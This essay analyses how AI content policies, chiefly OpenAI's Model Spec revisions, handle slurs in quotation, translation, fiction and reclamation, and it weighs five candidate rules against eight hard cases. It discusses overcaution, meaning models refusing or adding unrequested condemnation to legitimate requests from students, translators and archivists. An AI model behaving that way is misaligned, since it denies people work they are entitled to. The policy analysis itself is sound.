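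The April version, published by OpenAI (2025), kept February's wording on slurs and on transformation.

### Does the transformation exception still cover slurs?

In February 2025 OpenAI replaced "never refuse" with an instruction to comply with "limited requests". The model may still translate, summarise or classify a user's text, and may now also format it or correct its grammar. Everything in the output has to come from that text, and the model should not add disallowed material, fill in missing parts or refine dangerous details.

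OpenAI said it kept the exception because a user who already has a text can do little more harm with a translation, and other tools could translate it anyway. It also said that some people, such as content moderators, need to process offensive material for their work. These reasons apply equally to a witness statement.

OpenAI didn't explain why it narrowed the exception. Slurs were probably not the reason, because a promise never to refuse would also have covered polishing a bomb recipe or translating sexual material about children. The blogger thezvi writes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that the new version divides disallowed content into three categories. "Prohibited" content is sexual material involving minors, which the model may not even transform. The model may transform "restricted" content, such as dangerous information and sensitive personal data, and "sensitive" content, such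 as erotica and gore.

In thezvi's summary, hateful content has its own rule, so it is in none of these categories. That could affect the legal assistant, since the exception now overrides only the policies on restricted and sensitive content. In 2024 slurs were in the same rule as erotica and gore, and the exception clearly covered all three. By moving slurs to the rule on hatred, OpenAI may have unintentionally put them outside the exception.

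If so, the legal assistant would need the permission for critical, analytical or educational contexts, and translating evidence for a lawyer doesn't clearly fit any of these. Tightening the comedian's biography is much like correcting its grammar, but the exception wouldn't help him if it didn't cover slurs.

A sensible model would probably translate the statement anyway, because OpenAI instructs its models to consider a rule's intent as well as its wording, and the legal assistant already has the text. But a reviewer who applied the categories strictly could mark the translation as a violation. OpenAI could remove the doubt by stating that the exception covers hateful content.

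### October 2025: quoting propaganda

By 27 October 2025, the permission in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covered only references and depictions "from an objective point of view". OpenAI had also added that phrase and an example about quotation to a neighbouring rule, which forbids helping violent extremists but allows critical, discouraging or factual discussion of them.

In the example, a user asks for extremist propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites", along with an explanation of why it is harmful. OpenAI gives an approved reply and a rejected one, both of which quote the sentence "Jews are parasites" and date it to the 1930s. The approved reply attributes the sentence to an antisemitic leaflet, states that it is quoted for education, and explains that the language portrays people as vermin. The rejected reply attributes it to historical materials and adds that it was a common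 slogan. OpenAI objects that the rejected reply lacks context or critical framing.

Both replies would pass a use–mention test. Each puts the hateful sentence in quotation marks and attributes it to someone else, and neither calls anyone a parasite. Wilson's substitution also works for the rejected reply, since "Those words were a common slogan at the time" means the same as the original. The replies differ in their critical framing, the surrounding words that mark the quotation as an object of criticism or study. The example therefore tests framing, and a reply can fail even though it only mentions the hateful sentence.

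Yadav and Bhardwaj made nearly the same distinction in their Hinglish test set, and it has the same drawback for a witness or historian who needs to record what somebody said without condemning it.

OpenAI may be demanding less criticism than the example suggests. The user asked why the propaganda was harmful, and the rejected reply doesn't say, so it would be a bad reply even if neutral quotation were acceptable. In a clearer example, the user would ask only which slogans appeared in antisemitic leaflets of the 1930s. The rule allows factual discussion, so a list of slogans with dates and sources should pass, but OpenAI's objection to the rejected reply suggests it might not.

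The words "objective point of view" make this harder to interpret, because objectivity usually means describing something without taking sides, yet the approved reply calls the propaganda dehumanising. The two are consistent if OpenAI considers it a fact that calling people parasites dehumanises them, which is a reasonable view. It would still be strange to require the criticism on grounds of objectivity when the user wanted only the facts.

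The phrase may restrict fiction more than quotation, because few novels try to be objective. A novelist who writes dialogue for a racist character depicts hatred from the character's point of view. Under February's wording, she could argue that the scene as a whole was critical of him, but under October's she might also have to argue that it was objective.

The propaganda example doesn't settle how the model should treat slurs, because "parasite" is an ordinary word and the example belongs to the rule on extremism. The rule on hateful content lists analytical and educational contexts as alternatives to critical ones, so its wording allows a dictionary entry to explain the f-slur without condemning it. A model trained on the propaganda example might still add a condemnation.

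OpenAI also changed the approved answer in the bomb example. In February the answer gave only the formula for the volume. In October it ended with a note that explosives can be dangerous and that the explanation was not for real use.

### Reclaimed slurs and consent

None of the rules on slurs in these versions mentions reclamation. Whether the comedian breaks the ban on "hateful content targeting protected groups", which "includes slurs", depends on how a reader interprets it. If a slur counts only when it is part of an attack on a group, he has broken no rule, because he isn't attacking anyone. But if every slur counts as hateful content, he needs an exception, and a proud joke about himself is not obviously critical, analytical or educational.

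OpenAI lets users consent to some insults about themselves. Its rule against abuse includes an example in which a short, balding computer science professor asks the model to roast him, and the approved reply makes fun of his height and hairline. The professor can set the rule aside because it is a default. OpenAI notes that these characteristics aren't protected, and a user's consent can't override the ban on hateful content. If a gay comedian asked for a roast about being gay, the model would have much less room to comply, especially if he wanted it to include the f-slur.

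Meta's Hateful Conduct policy, which covers people's posts on Facebook and Instagram, generally bans slurs but lets people repeat them to condemn or report what someone else said. It also lets people reclaim slurs by using them about themselves or in an empowering way. Meta may remove a post if the writer's intention isn't clear.

The comedian can cite a clause of that policy in his defense. Meta's rule on quotation is also less strict than the one in OpenAI's propaganda example, since it lets a person report a slur without condemning it. The difference may be small in practice, because a moderator usually has to infer the writer's intention from the surrounding words, and a quotation without context could break either rule.

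Meta's policy may be more permissive partly because a social network hosts what people write, whereas a chatbot writes text itself. That difference matters more if the comedian asks the chatbot to invent jokes containing the slur than if he has written the biography and only wants it shortened.

When The Future of Free Speech (2023) applied a six-part test for incitement to hatred, AI companies' hate speech policies seemed even more restrictive than those of social networks. Posts on social networks circulate more widely, which is a reason to expect stricter rules there. The comparison predates the Model Spec, and it doesn't show that the AI companies' stricter rules were mistaken, because a slur can be demeaning without inciting anyone.

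### Why did OpenAI change the wording?

OpenAI has given specific reasons for some of its revisions, but not for those that matter most to quotation. It said the February 2025 version drew on experience from alignment research and from serving users around the world, which could explain almost any change. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI also announced that it would stop publishing a blog post for every update and instead put new versions in a public repository, where anyone can compare the wording. Readers can use the repository to date a change, but it often doesn't include the reason.

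For example, the phrase "from an objective point of view" was absent from the Model Spec on 11 April 2025 but present on 27 October. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two updates to the Model Spec in that period, on 12 September and 27 October, and neither summary mentions slurs or quotation. The September summary mentions improvements based on public input, so the phrase may have come from a survey that OpenAI had just published.

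In that survey, described in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries read prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four replies to each and explained their choices. OpenAI then had a model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

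In the October version, OpenAI added an example to the rule on hateful content that looks like a response to the disagreement about pseudoscience, since its timing and subject both fit the survey. In the example, a user asks for a paragraph arguing that "conversion therapy" for gay and trans people is harmful. OpenAI says the model should write it and comments that pseudoscientific practices "can be critiqued".

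The evidence linking the survey to the quotation clause is much weaker. OpenAI didn't name quoted slurs and propaganda among the areas of disagreement. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to its highest-level rules, which include the rule on hateful content. The participants never reviewed the Model Spec itself, so even if they had shown a clear preference about quotations, OpenAI would still have had to choose the wording.

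OpenAI gave a clearer reason for changing how its models refuse. In 2024, it wanted refusals to be no longer than a sentence and not to preach. In February 2025, the approved answer to a user who wanted to taunt a gay schoolmate was only "Sorry, I can't assist with that." By October, the approved answer declined to write taunts about someone's identity but offered to help the user get laughs without putting anyone down. The approved answer to a request for a roommate advertisement that excluded people by race had become an advertisement without that exclusion. In its September notes, OpenAI calls this approach "safe completion" and states that it should make replies near safety limits more helpful and transparent.

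This revision could affect innocent questions about slurs more than the new wording about objectivity does. The February reply doesn't explain what was wrong with the request, whereas the October reply identifies taunts about identity as the problem. Kim and Kim's results on explained refusals suggest that training on replies like the October examples could help OpenAI's models distinguish the student from the schoolboy, though their experiments used another company's model and weren't about slurs.

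OpenAI also says it wants to protect its reputation, a general motive that critics have long suspected. One of the three objectives in the 2024 draft was to "reflect well on OpenAI", and the company's goals in 2025 included protecting itself from legal and reputational harm. Fear of embarrassing screenshots fits these goals, but OpenAI doesn't give it as the reason for any of its rules on slurs.

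### December 2025 and August 2026

OpenAI has since announced two more updates, and neither announcement mentions slurs or quotation. The December 2025 version added principles for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI explains in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) that teenagers have different developmental needs from adults. The new principles add to the rules that apply to everyone and are meant, among other things, to reduce teenagers' exposure to potentially harmful content.

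The principles could affect how models handle slurs because many people who ask about slurs are at school. A cautious model might give a 15-year-old a substitute for a word it would print in full for an adult. But a student who finds the slur in a set text still needs to know what it means, and nothing in OpenAI's announcement suggests that the model should refuse to explain it.

The August 2026 update added guidance on relationships between teenagers and chatbots, questions that rest on false premises, and being clear about a model's capabilities and limits. It also removed advice meant for older models. OpenAI mentions small, unspecified edits in both updates, so the rule on slurs may have changed slightly, but the company hasn't announced a new approach.

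### Detailed rules and general principles

*SpecEval* (2025), a proposal for testing models against their developers' published documents, contrasts OpenAI's long list of detailed guidelines with Anthropic's "constitution", a set of principles that the company uses to train its Claude models.

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 relies mostly on the model's judgement. Its short list of absolute prohibitions includes weapons of mass destruction and child sexual abuse material, but not slurs. This approach avoids the kind of gap that OpenAI may have created when it moved slurs from one category to another. But general principles make it harder for a lexicographer to predict whether the model will print a particular word, or to show that a refusal was a mistake.

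Google's policy falls somewhere between the two. Google may make exceptions for educational purposes, which plainly include a lexicographer's work, but it doesn't commit to making them.

### Do models follow the rules?

A model may still refuse to discuss slurs even if its developer's written rules allow it to. In both the February and October 2025 versions of the Model Spec, OpenAI acknowledged that its released models did not yet fully reflect the document. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as partly an account of current behaviour and partly a target for training.

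OpenAI published early results on how well its models followed the February 2025 version, along with the prompts it used. Those results covered a broad range of situations. Testing the quotation rules would require requesting the same slur or slogan for different purposes and recording whether the model refused, used a stand-in or added unrequested criticism.

Research on moderation gives indirect evidence about other companies' models. The Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech* describes a study by Fasching and Lelkes, who had several systems judge 1.3 million generated sentences. Most were hostile, but some were neutral or positive, such as "All [slur] are great people". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service treated slurs as harmful even in positive sentences. Other systems seemed to give more weight to the sentence's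 overall sentiment.

Claude and Mistral's service may have been right about that sentence. It uses the slur, and the compliment doesn't remove the contempt that most theories attribute to the word. Calling people by a slur while praising them is neither quoting it nor reclaiming it, so the result doesn't show how either system would handle the assault victim's statement or the comedian's biography.

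The study also measured labels rather than refusals, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet is older than Anthropic's 2026 constitution, so the results can't show whether Claude follows the current document. They do indicate that different developers' systems can label a slur differently even when given the same sentence.

Even if a model followed the Model Spec perfectly, the student might not get an answer. OpenAI reserves the right to add precautions outside the model, such as blocking specific requests, and says the Model Spec does not cover them. A separate filter could therefore block her question before the model applied the permission for educational contexts.

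## Which rule copes best with the hard cases?

OpenAI's written rules leave it unclear whether a model may translate the assault victim's statement or edit the comedian's biography. A developer who wanted one simple rule about slurs instead would have at least five candidates:

- Ban the string: refuse if a slur appears in the request or would appear in the reply.
- Allow any mention: print a slur to refer to the word or report someone's words, but never use it.
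- Require critical framing: print a mentioned slur only if the surrounding words mark it as an object of criticism or study.
- Expurgate by default: write a stand-in such as "the n-word", and print the slur in full if the user asks.
- Let users or developers choose: print slurs if the product's developer permits it and the user has switched them on.

Eight requests make a reasonable test:

1. A reader wants the full title of Randall Kennedy's history of the n-word, which begins with the word itself.
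2. An archivist wants a transcription of a nineteenth-century letter that contains the n-word.
3. The legal assistant wants the assault victim's testimony translated.
4. A novelist wants dialogue for a racist sheriff.
5. A forum's moderation team wants a list of slurs to look out for.
6. The comedian wants help with an essay in which he calls himself the f-slur.
7. He also wants the chatbot to call him that.
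8. The schoolboy wants his insult written as a "quotation" from a made-up story, with his classmate's name in it.

A sensible assistant would help with the first six cases and refuse the schoolboy. People can reasonably disagree about calling the comedian the f-slur. The table shows the result of applying each rule without any other safety rules. "Yes" means the system completes the task and prints the slur.

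| Request | Ban the string | Allow any mention | Require critical framing | Expurgate by default | Users or developers choose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy's title | No | Yes | Disputed | On request | If switched on |
| Old letter | No | Yes | Disputed | On request | If switched on |
| Testimony | No | Yes | Disputed | On request | If switched on |
| Racist dialogue | No | Disputed | Disputed | On request | If switched on |
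| Moderation list | No | Yes | Yes | On request | If switched on |
| Comedian's essay | No | Disputed | No | On request | If switched on |
| Calling him the f-slur | No | No | No | On request | If switched on |
| Schoolboy's "quotation" | No | Disputed | Disputed | On request | If switched on |

Three of the rules treat all eight requests alike because none of them depends on why the user wants the word. The ban rules out all eight. Expurgation and user settings both allow the schoolboy's insult, the first if he asks for it and the second if he finds the right setting. The two rules about mention distinguish between the requests, but they leave many of the answers in dispute.

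### The disputed cells

The subtitle of Kennedy's book, "The Strange Career of a Troublesome Word", arguably provides enough critical framing. A reviewer who disagreed would have the chatbot add a comment on racism even when the user only wants to find the book in a library.

The old letter and the testimony contain no criticism of the slur, and adding some to the text would falsify it. The chatbot could satisfy the rule by putting a note before the transcription or translation instead, but an archivist with 4,000 letters would get a note with every one.

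The novelist's case is harder because nobody has said the sheriff's line before she asks for it. If invented speech counts as a mention, the schoolboy's line also qualifies, but if it doesn't, the novelist can't get her dialogue. The schoolboy's line differs from hers because it names a real boy who will have to read it, and a rule based on mention doesn't cover that difference.

Requiring critical framing makes this worse. The schoolboy can meet the requirement by adding "which is a horrible thing to say" and still send the note. The novelist might not meet it in any single scene, because she may take three hundred pages to show what is wrong with her sheriff.

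The comedian's essay shows why a rule that allows slurs only when they are mentioned fails on reclaimed use. He is calling himself the word, not quoting someone or discussing it. A defender of the rule could say that the whole essay counts as quotation because the model merely reproduces its user's words. But then the schoolboy could write his own note and ask the chatbot to correct the spelling, so a model following the rule has to either refuse the comedian or help them both.

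Journalists' rules have the same gap. The Diversity Style Guide (2015), citing a stylebook supplement from an association of LGBTQ journalists, allows the f-slur only in a quotation and only for a compelling reason. A gay reporter who used the word to describe himself would break that rule.

Whether the chatbot should call the comedian the f-slur depends on what a model can do as a speaker, and the theories of reclamation mostly give a model no standing to use the word in a reclaimed sense. He also loses little if the chatbot refuses, since it can still greet him warmly without the word. If he wants the line for his act, the chatbot can write it for another character to say.

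### What a news agency, a dictionary and the courts print

AP, a news agency that supplies stories to other newsrooms, comes close to expurgating slurs by default. Its rules let reporters print a slur only in a direct quotation and only for a compelling reason, and reporters must first try to convey the sense of the remark without the word (Associated Press, 2024). If offensive language stays in a story, a note at the top warns the editors who receive it. The AP Stylebook reprints these rules, and the restriction on slurs was still on AP's website in January 2026, according to the Catholic League's *Obscenities Cited in AP, New York Times and Washington Post* (2026).

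AP doesn't want to be a "conduit" for hate, but it also considers what its customers want. Tom Kent explained in *Too vulgar to print?* that the agency used hyphens and bleeps because most subscribers still wanted certain obscenities obscured. He was writing about obscenities in general, and he added that readers who need the exact word to understand a story should get it "one way or another". Daniszewski explained in *Why we quoted the president's vulgarity* how the agency applied its rule when President Trump called some countries "shitholes". That story would have been hard to report without the word.

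Subscribers can still change what AP sends them. When Barack Obama said the n-word in a 2015 discussion of racism, AP reportedly sent out the word intact, but NBC News and CBS News replaced most of its letters with dashes. HuffPost's *What are we afraid of?* reports this second-hand and adds that CBS also aired a recording with the word intact.

In 2020 AP went further than its general rule and adopted a string ban on one phrase, a racist nickname for COVID-19. It told journalists not to print the nickname even in a direct quotation, and to write instead that the speaker had used a racist slur for the disease (Missouri State University, 2020). The paraphrase conveys the main point, but readers can't check whether the nickname deserved that description.

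Other newsrooms have different rules. By August 2017, *The Wall Street Journal* allowed most vulgarities in direct quotations but still put dashes in racial epithets, according to Poynter (2017). A columnist at *The Economist*, quoted by Poynter (2014), argued for more openness, saying that reporting a slur, like publishing a photograph of an injured victim, does not repeat the harm. The comparison also supports AP's caution, because the agency requires disturbing photographs to be newsworthy and sometimes adds warnings to them.

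Merriam-Webster prints slurs in full for anyone who looks them up. Its guide, *How to Use the Dictionary*, explains that defining a word doesn't mean approving of it, because a dictionary's role is to record how people use the language. Labels such as "offensive" and "disparaging" mark words that people commonly use with intent to hurt, or that are likely to offend even without that intent.

Some words need more than a label. Merriam-Webster's entry for the n-word has a usage paragraph that distinguishes between speakers. According to that paragraph, Black people don't always intend or take their own uses of the word as offensive, though many object to those uses too, and anyone else who applies it to a Black person is expressing contempt. The definition now begins "used as an insulting and contemptuous term", which is close to what Delphine Abraham wanted in 1998.

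The company's entry for the f-slur is less careful. It defines the word as "a gay person" before adding that people use it as a term of abuse, which is the order Abraham objected to. It also doesn't mention reclamation, so it leaves out the comedian's usage. Dictionary.com has a note that some gay people use the word positively about themselves.

Labels can also mislead. Merriam-Webster dropped "often contemptuous" from a slur for Native Americans in 1910, and its desk dictionary didn't carry a warning again until 1983, according to a timeline in Mother Jones' *“Often Contemptuous” and “Usually Offensive”* (2013). By 2003 the label was "usually offensive". Defector's *The Annotated History of a Slur* argues that "usually" made it easier for the owner of Washington's football team to claim that the team's name, the same slur, wasn't racist. A chatbot that attaches a mild warning to every slur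 could give readers a similar impression.

American courts mostly print the n-word in full and don't explain why. Kennedy and Volokh searched a legal database and found more than 9,500 opinions since 2000 that spell it out, and about a third as many with a shortened form. In federal appeals courts and the Supreme Court, the full word was about four and a half times as common as a shortened form. In the few oral arguments with transcripts, it was only twice as common as "n-word", so lawyers and judges seem more reluctant to say it than to write it.

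The two professors favour quoting, but their counts are easy to check. They also found a rare instance of a court explaining why it quoted slurs. In 2020 the Colorado Supreme Court said it was reproducing them reluctantly "to give an uncensored account of the facts".

An accurate transcript can matter to the result of a case. Jurors sometimes have to decide whether a speaker said the n-word with a final vowel or with a hard "r". In one homicide case, a friend of the dead man testified that the first form meant a friend and the second was racist. "The n-word" covers both forms, so a transcript that used only that phrase would have lost the distinction he was making.

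In a 2008 labour case, a judge asked witnesses not to repeat the slur after its first use. The judge then couldn't tell whether one man had said the slur or the phrase "the N-word", because the witness quoting him might have been following the instruction.

### Who bears each rule's mistakes

| Rule | Typical mistake | Who bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the string | Refuses to quote or explain a slur | Students, translators, victims and people who reclaim the word |
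| Allow any mention | Refuses reclaimed use, or accepts a fake quotation | The comedian, or the schoolboy's classmate |
| Require critical framing | Demands comment where none belongs | Witnesses, archivists and novelists |
| Expurgate by default | Hides a word that the reader needed | Readers who don't know what to ask for |
| Users or developers choose | Applies one person's choice to another | Users of strict products, and victims outside the conversation |

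Banning the string produces the most refusals, but it protects the developer and readers who don't want to see a slur. It protects the classmate less than he might expect, because the schoolboy can still insult him without using the f-slur.

People enforcing a rule can make the same mistake as a filter, as cases at universities show. FIRE, which campaigns for free speech on American campuses, has investigated 105 cases since the start of 2020 in which someone faced possible punishment over a racial epithet, and most concerned mentions. The group has an interest in finding such cases, so its count can't show how common they are. Its president cites a 2007 case in which Brandeis University found Donald Hindley guilty of harassment after he explained and condemned a slur for Mexican immigrants in class.

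Expurgation looks like the cautious choice, and in many sentences it removes almost no information. Responding to Kennedy and Volokh, a columnist at Above the Law mocked the idea that readers would have learned more from a post about the n-word if it had spelled the word out. That is fair when everyone knows the stand-in, and Merriam-Webster has an entry for *N-word* that dates its first known use to 1985. But a moderation team searching for abuse needs the slur itself, because it can't expect to find abuse by searching for "the k-word".

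Replacing a slur with a stand-in can also favour one side in a dispute. The Volokh Conspiracy describes a racial harassment appeal in which briefs from the NAACP (a civil rights organisation) and a group of academics printed the n-word in full. The academics wrote that they did so reluctantly, to expose the violence of the language. The employer, which was defending its win in the lower court, consistently used "n-word" in its brief instead. It may have had other reasons for doing so, but a softened account of an insult tends to help whoever is accused of tolerating it. A model that softened the assault victim's statement could disadvantage him in the same way.

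Settings are appealing because they let people decide for themselves. A publisher could allow slurs for its novelists, and a school could block them. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude over its models partly because it expects those who impose overly strict limits to lose customers. That pressure helps a novelist, who can try another product, but a pupil usually can't replace the homework software her school has chosen.

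The company also acknowledges that a model running inside another firm's product can't detect whether there is a user separate from the developer. The message "I consent to slurs" may therefore come from a template that the reader never saw. The schoolboy's classmate isn't a user, so no setting records what he would have chosen.

### Asking users who they are

A chatbot can't reliably apply an exception for in-group speakers, because it has only the user's word for which group they belong to, and the schoolboy can type "I'm gay" as easily as the comedian can. A developer might still try adding one to accommodate the comedian, since most theories of reclamation make the speaker's group relevant.

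Checking whether a user is gay would be worse, because it is hard to think of evidence that a company could decently ask for, and in countries that punish homosexuality a record of the answer could put the user in danger. Even in research on reclaimed slurs, Chance and colleagues had to screen volunteers with an intrusive survey covering race, ethnicity, pronouns and sexuality. Those volunteers had agreed to take part and could withdraw, whereas the comedian only wants his essay edited.

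An identity exception would also mean treating users differently according to the identity they declare. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Race-Based Speech Restrictions* describes a flyer from law student groups about who may say the n-word. Under the flyer's rule, readers who were "black or mixed with black" could do what they wanted, and everyone else could "never" say it. Volokh thinks this rule is wrong as a matter of manners and would be illegal if a university made it official.

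The flyer's rule is more defensible as a matter of manners than he allows, at least for reclaimed use, because a white student who greets a friend with the n-word is doing something different from a Black student who does. But it is a mistake to apply the same test to quotation, where the speaker's race matters much less. A chatbot that followed the flyer would translate testimony containing the word for a Black legal assistant but not for a white one.

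The developer can avoid most of this by basing the rule on whom the text attacks. The comedian's essay attacks nobody, and that is clear from the text whether or not he is gay. A straight man who asks for help with the same essay is being dishonest, and his readers may be angry when they find out, but that is a poor reason to make every gay user prove he is gay.

### A stand-in by default, with two amendments

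Of the five rules, expurgating by default copes best because it can serve all six people who ought to get help, though it needs two amendments.

The first is that a request for exact words should count as a request for the slur. The reader who wants a book title, the archivist, the legal assistant and the moderators have all asked for something that a stand-in would spoil, so they shouldn't have to ask twice. Someone who wants a summary of a trial hasn't asked for exact words and can have the stand-in. The novelist could say which she wants once, at the start of her conversation.

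Under the second amendment, the model refuses to write text that uses the slur to attack a real person or group, even in quotation marks. This rules out the schoolboy's "quotation" but not the comedian's essay. It doesn't settle whether the chatbot should call the comedian the f-slur, since he is inviting the word and nobody is attacking him. A developer could reasonably make that an exception or leave it to a setting.

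This again requires judging context, and classifiers and models make errors when they do that. But an uncertain system would now have a better fallback than refusing. If it wasn't sure about the archivist, it could transcribe the letter and replace the slur with a bracketed note saying that the system had removed the word, which would avoid the confusion in the labour case. The archivist would have most of his transcription and could ask for the missing word.

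Some abuse would still get through. The schoolboy could leave out his classmate's name and add it later. He could do more damage by asking for a first-person essay in which the author comes out as gay and calls himself the f-slur. He could then post it under his classmate's name. The chatbot might be unable to tell that request from the comedian's. Asking whether the author is gay wouldn't help, because the schoolboy would say yes.
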